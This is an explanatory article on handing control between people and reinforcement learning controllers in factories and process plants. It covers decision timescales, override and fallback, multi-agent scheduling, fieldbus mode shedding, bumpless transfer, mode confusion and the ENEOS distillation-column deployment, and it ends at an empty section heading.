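# Switching control between people and reinforcement learning systems in manufacturing

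## Who makes production decisions, and what it means to hand them over

Reinforcement learning produces a control rule by trial and error, usually in a simulation, instead of having an engineer write the rule. Factories and process plants have begun to let these controllers make decisions that operators, engineers and planners used to make, such as how far to open a valve, which job a machine takes next, or how to rearrange a schedule after a fault. People remain on site and can usually step in. Research on switching control between people and these controllers covers who should decide at a given moment, what should trigger a switch, how the switch should happen and how reliable it is.

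When a milling machine breaks down mid-shift, a learned scheduler might reassign its waiting jobs to two other machines within ten seconds. The shift planner might prefer to let the jobs wait, because the maintenance crew has just phoned to say the repair will take fifteen minutes, and moving the jobs means changing the tools on both of the other machines. Both plans are reasonable given the information behind them, but only one can be carried out. If nobody decided beforehand which plan takes priority, the outcome depends on how someone happened to configure the software.

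### How long a decision can wait

The most important difference between production decisions here is how much time they allow, because that determines whether a person can take part at all. ISA-95, an industry standard, sorts a manufacturer's activities into levels, and the OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* summary gives their time frames. Automatic control of the equipment (Level 2) responds in fractions of a second. Detailed scheduling, dispatching and maintenance (Level 3) run on anything from seconds to days, and business planning (Level 4) on days to months. At Level 3, "real time" means a few seconds after an event on the shop floor, while at Level 4 it can mean a few hours after the end of the shift.

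| Decision | Time it allows | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve positions, motor speeds | Fractions of a second | An automatic controller; an operator sets the target |
| Dispatching: which waiting job a free machine takes next | Seconds to minutes | Rules in software, which operators and engineers correct |
| Routing: which machine or vehicle a job goes to | Seconds to minutes | Scheduling software; shift staff during disruptions |
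| Maintenance: when to stop a machine for work | Minutes after a failure, otherwise hours to days | Maintenance planners and engineers |
| Order planning: what to make, and by when | Days to months | Planners, with business software |

The last column varies from plant to plant, and the rows overlap. For example, the trade magazine Control Global places the basic production schedule at Level 4, while the detailed version of the same schedule belongs to Level 3.

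In dispatching, people and software already share the work. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a paint shop where blue products need an extra treatment after painting. If the treatment machine fails, the people in charge stop the paint booths from producing more blue products, whereas a fixed dispatching rule may keep producing them until none are left waiting. A learned scheduler in such a plant therefore replaces a rule and a person working together, a combination that is harder to outperform than the rule alone.

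### Authority and how it changes hands

Authority is the power to issue commands that the equipment or schedule will follow. In an ordinary control loop, the declared mode, manual or automatic, shows who has authority, but a production schedule may have no such label. Priority is the rule that determines whose command prevails when a person and a computer both issue one. When the software gives priority to the newest automatic plan, the scheduler could override the planner in the example, even if the planner is formally responsible for the schedule.

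A handover is a change of authority that both sides are prepared for, and it can go in either direction between person and controller. In an override, a person takes authority, or replaces a single decision, without the controller initiating or accepting the change. For example, the planner can override one decision by putting a job back in the broken machine's queue, while the scheduler still makes the rest. In a fallback, authority passes automatically from the learned controller to a simpler one when a set condition is met, such as an implausible sensor reading.

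If people don't take the work back, they can share it with a learned controller in roughly three ways. They can approve each action before it happens. They can supervise, letting the controller act by itself while a person watches and has the right to intervene. Or they can delegate fully, setting goals and limits in advance and looking at the results afterwards. Approval isn't possible for the fastest decisions in the table, because nobody can approve valve movements several times a second.

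The choice is less obvious for rescheduling after a breakdown. *BOLT* (2026) studies learned scheduling for workshops where machines and transport vehicles need a common plan. After a machine failure, its learned policy produced a new plan in 7 seconds for a problem with 50 modules and in 14 seconds for one with 80. A genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidate schedules by variation and selection, took between 33 and 120 seconds, but the learned policy's plans were 4.8 to 9.5% longer. If the planner needs two minutes to check the new plan, the learned policy's speed brings no benefit, and the plant would do better to run the slower search in the meantime and let the planner check that result. Fast learned rescheduling is useful mainly where the plan takes effect at once.

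Micron, the memory-chip maker, found a way to keep human approval without slowing the decisions themselves. *Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes learned agents from the company minds.ai in Micron's working fabs (chip factories). Whenever a tool becomes idle, it scores each waiting job on a weighted combination of several factors and takes the job with the highest score. Engineers used to set the weights by hand, which is impractical for hundreds of tools whose workload keeps changing. The agents now set them for each tool. At first the agents ran in shadow mode, computing changes and expected results while the engineers' own settings stayed in force. Then the engineers accepted or refused the recommendations shift by shift, two shifts a day, and eventually the agents ran autonomously. Because each approval covered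 a batch of settings for half a day, the engineers could give it some thought, which would be impossible for every dispatch.

Sood and colleagues, who all work for minds.ai or Micron, report more wafers through the bottleneck tools with "virtually no downsides". The chart behind this claim is a little flattering because it shows zero for any shift in which the agent brought no improvement or did harm, on the grounds that the plant then reverts to the engineers' default settings. Reverting is a sensible safeguard, but readers cannot tell from the chart how harmful the bad recommendations were.

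Supervision, the middle position between human and machine control, depends partly on the supervisor's skills, which may fade when a machine does the daily work, and on the supervisor's power to refuse the machine's decisions. Laws on AI add oversight duties. In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, a survey of 39 papers, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue that the literature repeatedly confuses making an automated decision understandable to a worker with giving the worker the standing to accept, override or negotiate it. A screen can show the reasons for a new routing but have no button for rejecting it. The survey found no validated system in the published literature that connects live measurement of workers' fatigue or mental load to scheduling decisions and then to feedback from the workers. Its search did not cover companies' internal systems, so some may exist.

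### Learning a policy from rewards

A reinforcement learning *agent* is a decision-making program that repeatedly receives a description of its surroundings, the *state*, and picks an *action*. It then gets back a number, the *reward*, which scores the result. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays mostly a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

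r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

For example, Kröger and colleagues simulated a paint shop modelled on a real plant. The state is a list of 121 numbers that encode the colour and due date of up to ten products waiting for the paint booths, the products in the stations before the booths, the queues in the stations after them, which stations are down, the current colour in each booth, and the total number of products in the system. There are five actions. Four of them choose a colour and send the product of that colour with the earliest due date into the booth, and the fifth is to wait for a new product to arrive.

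The reward combines three measures, with weights the researchers chose by judgement: 5 for long delays, 0.6 for time spent on colour changes, and 0.4 for deviation from the planned finishing time. The delay term also grows for products that never get finished. Without such a penalty, an agent could avoid all colour changes by painting nothing.

Kröger and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN estimates the long-run reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps. They ran 100 simulations at each level of load. On average, PPO used 31.7 time units of setup per product, compared with 83.2 for the rule that always takes the earliest due date, and it left 54 products unfinished, compared with 73. DQN kept closest to the due dates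 but left 145 products unfinished, so it did well on one part of its reward at the expense of another.

Kröger and colleagues compared their agent with dispatching rules alone. They point out that a fair comparison would be with a rule and a human operator together, and nobody has run that test on their plant. The agent's state also explains why the planner in the milling example might be right. In the paint shop, the agent's input records whether a station is up or down, but not how long the repair will take. A planner who has just heard the repair time from the maintenance crew has information that the policy cannot use, however long it trains, and this seems to be one of the better reasons for an override.

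People still influence delegated decisions by choosing the reward weights. At Micron, engineers set these weights according to current demand, for instance to favour throughput over the time a product spends in the fab. They decide what counts as a good result, and do so earlier and much less often than if they made each production decision themselves.

### Several agents on one production line

Decisions arise at many places in a factory, and one approach is to give each place its own agent. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several controllers, each with its own observations and actions, to perform well together. In *Phase-Aware Guidance Injection for Recurrent MAPPO in Assembly-Line Disruption Recovery*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an assembly line with five stations, each of them an agent. Machine faults, absent workers and emergency orders disrupt the line.

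The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026), in *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, write it as

M = ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, Ω, γ⟩

On the five-station line the symbols have the following meaning.

- N is the number of agents, here 5.
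- S is the set of possible states of the whole line: every queue, every fault, every due date. No station sees all of it.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to station i. Each station has four: take the job with the earliest due date, take the shortest job, process in parallel, or transfer and resequence work. The five choices at one moment form the joint action **a**, of which there are 4⁵ = 1,024.
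- T(s′ | s, **a**) is the probability that the line moves from state s to state s′ after the joint action **a**. Random faults enter here.
- Rᵢ(s, **a**) is the reward to station i. In this case all five stations receive the same one.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that station i can receive, and Ω is the function that generates them from the full state. A station's observation oᵢ is a list of 12 numbers on its availability, its queue, current disruptions and the time.
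- γ is the discount factor, here 0.99, so that a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Each station has a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which gives the probability of each action for a given local observation. (Huang and colleagues also give the policies a memory of earlier steps.) The aim is to find the five policies that together make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible. The reward at each step is

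jobs finished − 0.1 × jobs in queues − estimated overdue jobs − 0.2 × transfers

With three jobs finished, ten waiting, one overdue and two transfers, every station gets 3 − 1 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

That single number causes the credit assignment problem. A transfer at station 2 may have made the job overdue while stations 4 and 5 did everything right, but they all receive 0.6. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2022), in *A review of the applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning in smart factories*, note that some agents become "lazy" under a shared reward: they contribute little because training gives them no sign that their own actions matter. One remedy they describe is QMIX, which estimates a value for each agent's action and combines these into a team value so that each agent's best choice is also part of the best joint choice.

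The other standard difficulty is non-stationarity. Suppose station 3 has learned what to do when its queue is short. Station 2 is still learning and starts sending work in bursts. Station 3 now gets the same twelve numbers as before and takes the same action, but the result is different. Each agent's environment appears to change because it includes the other agents. Learning the value of joint actions avoids this, but the method then has to explore 1,024 combinations instead of a single station's four actions. The 2022 review also describes a compromise from semiconductor scheduling, by Waschneck and colleagues in 2018. They trained one agent at a time while conventional rules ran the other work centres, then let the agents take turns learning. However, the agents had to be retrained if the number of machines changed.

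People also make the environment shift. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt wrote in 2022 that workers behave unpredictably, that a model should not treat them as a fixed part of the surroundings, and that most of the research had neglected this. The point applies especially to overrides. If a planner replaces station 2's action, stations 3 to 5 receive work in a pattern that their policies may never have encountered in training, so one correction can affect more than the job that prompted it.

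A common way to address both difficulties is to train with global information and act on local information. During training on the assembly line, a second network, called a central critic, receives the observations of all five stations, 60 numbers in total. It uses them to estimate how well the line is doing and to evaluate the actions of the individual policies. The critic is not used in operation, and each station's policy chooses its actions from that station's 12 numbers. This keeps decisions fast and reduces communication, but no agent on the running line receives observations from the whole line.

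*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the Politecnico di Milano and the chip maker STMicroelectronics, uses one central policy for an entire simulated fab instead of separate agents. Whenever a piece of equipment becomes free, the policy scores the candidate lots, sometimes thousands of them, and selects one. The policy has no other learning agents to adapt to, but credit assignment is still hard because the effect on the whole fab shows only over thousands of actions. Yeganeh and colleagues therefore use an immediate reward for each decision, which penalises long processing, idle equipment and corrosion risk, and a delayed reward for changes in the fab's output and utilisation.

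In their design, a filter overrides the policy by removing any action the process does not allow before it can reach the equipment. Huang and colleagues used a less strict method on the assembly line. A trained policy gives each action a preference score, and they add to it a bias from an outside source, multiplied by a strength α. At α = 0 the policy decides alone, and a larger α gives the outside advice more influence. The advice applies only from when the line reports a disruption until the estimated number of overdue jobs has stayed at zero for five steps in a row, after which the policy decides alone again. With advice from handwritten rules, the time to recover after a disruption fell from 8.1 steps to 5.3, and with advice from a language model it fell to 6.2. In a series of runs with the handwritten rules, recovery was fastest at α = 4 and somewhat slower at 5. None of the advice came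 from people, but a planner's instruction could presumably be added in the same way. The five-step wait is a simple guard against handing control back too early.

### An architecture in three layers

In 2022 Bahrpeyma and Reichelt reviewed multi-agent learning for scheduling, transport, maintenance, energy and work with robots, and concluded that it was among the most suitable AI techniques for factories. By August 2026 they were more guarded. They still regarded learned agents as the natural choice for frequent, local, coordinated decisions, but placed these agents between two other kinds of system.

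In the proposed design, Layer 1 is semantic reasoning by a large language model. The model interprets situations and goals in ordinary language, breaks goals into subgoals and communicates with operators. This layer runs slowly because a language model usually takes much longer to answer than a small numerical network, and its outputs are treated as proposals that need checking. Layer 2 is adaptive cooperative control by the learned agents, whose policies take the current subgoal z as an additional input, πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, z). Layer 3 is assured execution, which consists of conventional controllers, monitoring software, limits on permitted actions and, where the plant requires it, an independently certified safety controller. This layer also includes safety interlocks, which are protective functions that overrule both the operator and the learned controller. A digital twin, a detailed simulation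 of the particular plant, supports all three layers for training and testing.

In the milling example, the planner might type that a certain order must leave today. Layer 1 would turn this into a subgoal, Layer 2 would choose jobs to meet it, and Layer 3 would block any command to start a machine whose guard is open. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt call the last layer "assured" rather than "deterministic" because a controller that always produces the same output for the same input can produce the same dangerous output every time. The evidence for safety therefore has to come from separate limits and checks.

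The division of labour is persuasive, but it leaves the planner's position somewhat unclear. Operators intervene at Layer 1, on the slow timescale. Someone who wants to stop a particular job in the next ten seconds needs a faster way to intervene, with a defined priority over Layer 2. A plant that adopted the architecture would have to add one.

Bahrpeyma and Reichelt know of no manufacturing system that combines a language-model planner, learned agents and an independently certified execution layer with a digital twin. The nearest candidates have the first two layers but not the third. They defined five levels of readiness: simulation only, validation in a digital twin, a physical pilot, continuous production, and certified safety-critical operation. Of the nine works they scored, eight had reached only the first level. The ninth was a physical pilot in which small tabletop robots formed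 patterns rather than manufacturing anything. Their search did not aim to be exhaustive, two of the nine works contain no language model, and companies may well run systems they have not described in public. Even so, the count is a good reason not to treat simulation results as factory experience.

For multi-agent learning without a language model, they cite one case of continuous production, at Micron. SEMI (2024), the chip industry's association, lists this work under the same title in a conference programme. The learned agents adjust the weights of a conventional dispatching rule, which still picks the job.

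## Manual and automatic modes in process control

Process plants have been switching control between people and machines for decades, one control loop at a time. In each loop, the process variable is the measurement that operators want to keep steady, such as the temperature of a tank. The setpoint is its target value, and the output is the command to the equipment, such as how far to open a steam valve, in percent. The controller repeatedly compares the process variable with the setpoint and calculates a new output.

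In automatic mode, most controllers calculate their output with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula. The proportional term depends on the present error, the difference between the setpoint and the process variable. The integral term adds up past errors and keeps changing until the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error changes, and many loops don't use it.

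### Who sets the target and who sets the valve

A control loop's mode determines where its setpoint and output come from. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for instruments that share a digital plant network, lists eight modes for a PID controller, five of which concern who or what has authority over the loop.

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
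| Manual | Has no effect on the valve | The operator |
| Automatic | The operator | The PID formula |
| Cascade | Another controller in the plant | The PID formula |
| Remote cascade | A separate computer | The PID formula |
| Remote output | Has no effect on the valve | A separate computer |

In a typical cascade, a temperature controller supplies the setpoint for a steam-flow controller. The other three modes are local override, in which the output follows an external signal; initialization manual, in which the path to the valve is incomplete; and out of service.

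A learned controller running on its own computer can enter such a loop through either of the remote modes. In remote output, it sends commands directly to the valve, bypassing the PID formula. In remote cascade, it supplies only a target, which engineers can cap, and the PID formula still makes the fast adjustments. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in a research factory in Darmstadt, where a learned controller decides which heating units run and at what temperature, while the existing local control still handles pumps and valves. Supplying only targets looks safer, because a poor target usually does damage more slowly than a poor valve command.

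The mode has four parts. The target mode is the one someone has requested, and the actual mode is the one the loop is in. The permitted modes are those the loop may enter, and the normal mode is the one it usually runs in. An operator who wants to hand control to the learned controller sets the target to remote cascade, but the actual mode may stay at automatic if the computer is not yet sending usable values. The simplest way to keep a learned controller out of a loop is to leave both remote modes off the permitted list.

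### When the remote computer stops responding

In remote cascade, the computer must renew the setpoint within a fixed time. If it misses the deadline, the loop marks the value as bad and drops to another mode, a step that fieldbus manuals call mode shedding. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, for a pressure transmitter with a built-in PID controller, lists eight options for shedding, each combining one of four fallback choices with one of two rules for returning.

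- A normal shed goes to cascade if the loop permits it, otherwise to automatic, and failing that to manual.
- A shed to automatic leaves the PID formula running, with the operator in charge of the setpoint.
- A shed to manual leaves the valve where it was until the operator moves it.
- A shed to the retained target goes to cascade if the target field still includes cascade, and otherwise to automatic.

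Each fallback option comes with either "normal return" or "no return". With "normal return", the target mode stays at remote cascade, so the loop can return to computer control once good values arrive. With "no return", the target mode changes too, and someone has to request the remote mode again.

Normal return suits short network faults, but if a computer keeps failing and recovering, control will switch back and forth without anyone deciding that it should. In Darmstadt, the rule-based controller takes over when a storage temperature leaves its limits, and learned control resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range. No return seems the better default for a newly installed learned controller, at least until the engineers know why it stopped, but someone then has to notice that it has stopped.

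The Darmstadt controller makes a decision every 180 seconds, so a 30-second deadline would make a loop shed in every cycle. A four-minute deadline would prevent this, but would leave the plant without a working controller for four minutes after a crash. Alternatively, a small program could resend the last value every few seconds, but then the loop would stay in remote mode even if the policy had crashed. No deadline can detect harmful setpoints that arrive on time. Detecting them requires a separate check on the state of the plant, with a verified backup controller ready to take over.

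### Changing over without a jump

Suppose an operator holds a valve at 60% in manual and wants to hand the loop to a proportional-integral controller. The tank is 5 degrees too cold and the controller adds 2 points of valve opening per degree, so its proportional term is 10. Its integral term still has the value 30 from the last time it ran. The output is the sum of the two:

10 + 30 = 40

Switching to automatic would therefore drop the valve from 60% to 40% at once, which cools a tank that is already too cold. The remedy is to choose the integral term so that the sum matches the operator's valve position:

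integral term = 60 − 10 = 50

The controller now starts at 10 + 50 = 60, so the valve does not jump. The code in the course notes *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* makes this correction, called bumpless transfer, on every cycle, so the controller follows the operator's valve position and can take over at any moment. Switching from automatic to manual is easier because the valve only has to stay where the controller left it.

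The valve may still start moving straight away, because the tank is still 5 degrees cold and the integral term grows from 50. With an integral time of ten minutes, the term rises by 1 point a minute for as long as the error lasts. In a question published by ISA, the automation society behind the ISA-95 levels, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that nearly everyone in his plants takes "bumpless" to mean that the setpoint also matches the process variable at the switch, so that the controller does nothing until one of them changes. Setpoint tracking does this by making the setpoint follow the measured temperature while the loop is in manual. The error and the proportional term are then zero, and the integral term has to be 60. However, the setpoint is now 5 degrees too low, and the operator has to remember to raise it.

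A controller without integral action can use a bias, a constant added to the output. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* explains that its controller adjusts the bias during manual operation until the computed output equals the operator's, and keeps that value after the switch. In the example, the bias would be 50. Rosemount's version returns the bias to the operator's original setting over a period called the balance time. With an original bias of 30 and a balance time of ten minutes, the valve would still move to 40% if the temperature stayed the same, but gradually.

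### Handing over to a learned policy

A learned policy may have nothing equivalent to reset. In the simplest case, it is a fixed function that maps current observations to an action. If it computes 40% for the tank's current state, it will command 40% regardless of what the operator was doing a second ago.

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch between an ordinary PID controller and a learned policy. The machine is an experimental fusion device, but the switch is well documented. The policy sets a coil voltage based on the vertical position of the plasma. The PID controller ran first, the policy took over for a preset window, and then control went back to the PID controller. Across seven runs, the average position error was mostly 1 to 5 millimetres both in the 100 milliseconds before the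 takeover and in the 100 milliseconds after it, and the policy used less voltage every time. This shows that a learned policy can take over a fast, unstable process without losing control of it. In one run shown in detail, however, the plasma drifted and oscillated more once its current began to fall, because the policy stayed the same while the system it controlled changed. Similarly, a few smooth minutes after a switch in a factory would be weak evidence that the policy will work well for the rest of the shift.

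Xing and colleagues also added an integral term outside the network. In simulation, it cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error from 14.1 to 3.1, compared with 6.7 for PID, but used more voltage. They added the term to remove lasting offsets, but engineers could presumably also preset such a term at the moment of transfer, as they do in a PID controller. There are three other ways to make the transfer smoother.

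One option is to include the last applied action among the policy's inputs. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Data to Valves* for chilled-water valves in a hotel's cooling system, again outside manufacturing. Their policy receives the measured valve position and a history of actions, and its reward falls whenever it changes its command, so training favours small moves. A fieldbus controller already reports its actual output to the remote computer, so the value of 60 in the example is available there.

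The input makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially if the operator's 60% position was rare in training. The policy may also learn to rely too much on the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that learn by imitating recorded decisions and end up repeating the previous action. This shortcut would work very well on plant records, because an operator may leave a valve alone for hours. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Training on rewards gives some protection, since a policy that only repeats its last action scores badly when the process drifts, but training that starts from operators' records still carries the hazard.

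Another way is to run the policy in shadow mode before the transfer, as Micron did with its dispatching agents, so that it recommends actions without controlling the equipment. The operator can compare the recommendations with the actual valve position and switch when the two are close. Since September 2026, Ali and colleagues have run a policy in shadow mode on 104 units in the hotel. They found, without risk to the guests, that the policy swings between extremes on one class of equipment it had never trained on.

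Shadow running cannot show the effects of the policy's own actions. In the tank example, the policy recommends 40%, the valve stays at 60%, and a minute later the policy receives a temperature that resulted from 60%. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) tests a different kind of controller in an "advisor mode" alongside recorded production batches, and that test has the same limit. Ali and colleagues similarly conclude that a separate test, a replay of sixty days of recorded data, establishes fitness to take control, but that only an active trial could show better results than the existing controller. Waiting for the policy to agree with the operator may also never end, since a policy worth installing will sometimes recommend something different.

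The remaining method is to limit how fast the command can change. At 2 points a minute, the 20-point gap between 60% and 40% takes ten minutes to close, so the operator has time to watch the temperature and take back control of the valve. Ali and colleagues allow 10 points per five-minute cycle, which is the same average rate in bigger steps. They measure the change from the last command the equipment carried out, whoever issued it. If they measured it from the policy's own last recommendation of 40%, the valve could jump there immediately.

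Unlike the other two methods, a rate limit holds regardless of what the network computes. But it slows necessary moves as much as unwanted ones. If a pump fails and the valve has to close by 20 points immediately, a limit that stretches the move over ten minutes is far too slow. A tight limit for the first minutes after a transfer and a looser one afterwards would reduce the problem, and an operator or a safety interlock should be able to bypass the limit entirely.

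### Being wrong about the mode

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about who or what is controlling a process. Suppose a new batch needs 80 degrees, and the operator leaves the tank's setpoint alone because they believe the learned controller is choosing it. If the loop shed to automatic an hour ago, it may still be holding 65. An operator may also change a setpoint in the belief that the loop is in automatic, only for the computer to overwrite it at the next cycle. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as a joint breakdown in which a person loses track of the configuration and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes.

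The classic studies of mode confusion come from aviation. A NASA report by Sarter and Woods (1993) on pilots and cockpit automation has a chapter entitled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Process operators can face the same problem, because a loop can change mode without a command from them. Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual* lists two causes of such changes, a mode change in a linked controller and a change in signal quality. In Rosemount's controller, for example, a bad measurement switches the loop to manual.

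The basic protection is a display that shows the actual mode next to the target mode. After a shed with normal return, the two differ, and the screen can highlight the loop. After a shed with no return, the target changes as well, so the two match again. A display that also compares the actual mode with the normal mode would detect this case, provided the normal field holds the remote mode. Rosemount's list of error conditions doesn't cover this case, because it has entries for local override and out of service but none for a shed.

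The mode label also has to be accurate. When Ali and colleagues tested their hotel system, they found that 78 of 104 units reported "ACTIVE" while the software was sending them no commands. They caught the fault before it reached the working system. If they had missed it, staff would have thought the learned controller was running valves that it was not controlling. A safer indicator would be based on the source of the last command the valve carried out.

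Alarms can draw attention to a change that nobody is looking for, but operators do not always act on them. Control Global's *Situation Critical* recounts an accident at a plant where high-level alarms had become so frequent that operators regarded them as a nuisance. Yokogawa's *Ensuring effective decision support in a crisis* reports that in the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people, someone acknowledged a level alarm but nobody acted on it. Operators there also tried to start the unit in manual although the procedure called for automatic, but nothing in the account suggests that they were mistaken about which mode they were in.

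A plant with hundreds of loops shouldn't sound an alarm at every mode change, because operators make most of the changes themselves and know about them. It should sound one only for changes that move authority without a request, such as a shed or an automatic return to the learned controller. These alarms need a high enough priority for operators to notice them. On Rosemount's scale, the system registers a priority 1 alarm without reporting it to the operator.

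## Reinforcement learning controllers in a chemical plant and a gas plant

Since early 2022, a reinforcement learning controller has operated two valves on a distillation column at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It uses factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that the control-system maker Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold that business to the ENEOS group, and ENEOS Materials now owns it. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several FKDPP controllers were running part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Nearly all the public information on both plants comes from the companies' press releases, interviews and talks, so the results below are the companies' own figures.

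### A column that operators ran by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used two valves to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat from other processes as possible. The waste heat costs nothing extra, but its supply varies, and steam from a boiler has to make up the difference. Rain or snow can also upset the column by suddenly changing the outside temperature. The operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article is part of the magazine's Yokogawa-sponsored coverage of a Yokogawa conference in 2026.

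The plant had already tried PID control and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to supply setpoints to PID loops, but neither could do the job. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told the conference that the company deliberately looked for such a task and did not want to replace automatic control where it already worked well. That makes economic sense, but it means that if the learned controller stops, no conventional controller can do the same work, and a person has to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes.

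Yokogawa describes the controller as changing the valve commands directly, which is closer to remote output than to remote cascade.

### Learning from about thirty trials

Dynamic policy programming, the core of FKDPP, keeps a preference Ψ(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(ηΨ(s, a)), where η sets how strongly it favours the action with the highest preference. Each update adds the newest evidence to the old preference:

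new Ψ(s, a) = Ψ(s, a) − M(s) + r + γM(s′)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. M is the average preference in a state, weighted by the current action probabilities.

Suppose that opening a valve slightly earns a reward 1 higher than closing it slightly, that both lead to equally good states, and that η is 1. The two actions start with equal preferences, so the policy opens the valve 50% of the time. This rises to 73% after one update and 88% after two. If a disturbance then makes closing look better by 1, the next update lowers it only to 73%, because the earlier evidence still counts. Accumulating evidence gradually helps the algorithm learn steadily from few and noisy samples.

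"Kernel" refers to a function that measures how similar two states are. The algorithm uses it to estimate preferences in a new state from similar states it has already tried. "Factorial" refers to splitting joint actions into individual moves. If each of ten valves has five possible moves, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, joint actions, but only 50 individual moves. With the two valves at Yokkaichi, the reduction would be small.

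The two technical papers that Yokogawa cites in its first announcement both concern a model of a vinyl acetate plant, not the Yokkaichi column. One of them, *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020), tested a close relative of FKDPP in a commercial plant simulator. The algorithm learned a stable policy without a model of the process and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art controller that had one.

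FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of its inventors, attributes this to the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into it. Much of that knowledge presumably goes into the reward function, whose design Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the algorithm, calls the key to reinforcement learning. The companies have not published the reward function for Yokkaichi, so outsiders cannot tell how it balances steam use against keeping the level steady.

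Fast learning shortens only a small part of a project. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan estimates that a typical installation takes one to two years, because the customer has to test and validate the controller before letting it control the plant. The Yokkaichi project took a year and a half, from August 2020 to February 2022.

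### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa (2022) and JSR built a simulator of the plant and trained the policy in it. They then checked it against past operating data, including data from when problems occurred, and against live data from the plant. One of their criteria was whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.

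For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The policy made one recommendation every 15 minutes, which left the operators enough time to review each one and would add up to about 17,500 decisions over the six months. Unlike in shadow mode, the valves carried out the accepted recommendations, so the engineers could see how the column responded to the policy's moves. They could not see what the rejected moves would have done, which was what they most needed to know before removing the operator. ENEOS has not published how many recommendations the operators rejected, which would have been a useful measure of how much they disagreed with the policy.

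### The 35-day run and the years after it

The policy controlled the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the companies had required at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control, and that the run ended when the plant closed for annual maintenance. The maintenance schedule set the end date, so the companies did not choose to end the run while the results still looked good.

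All the product met its specification, and the operators never took over. At their earlier pace, they would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in those 35 days. But Hasegawa also writes that the product only matched that of average periods of normal operation, and that the manually run column had made on-specification product most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. The companies demonstrated gains in labour and energy, but they don't report how often the operators had gone 35 days in a row without off-specification product, so readers can't fairly judge whether the controller improved quality.

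The field test resumed after the shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller. Over almost a year, it had handled a swing of about 40°C in the outside temperature. Steam use and the related CO₂ emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. The baseline is the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level in the column, so the percentage reduction for the whole plant must be smaller.

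By 2026, according to Sakura, the controller had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, but it may not have been the same controller throughout. The 2023 announcement presents it as a strength that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Yet Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which is based on interviews with the plant's staff, describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown. The policy that completed the 35 days is therefore apparently not the one that ran for the following year. The companies may count a revised version as the same model, or they may have had a later shutdown in mind.

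### Several controllers in one gas plant

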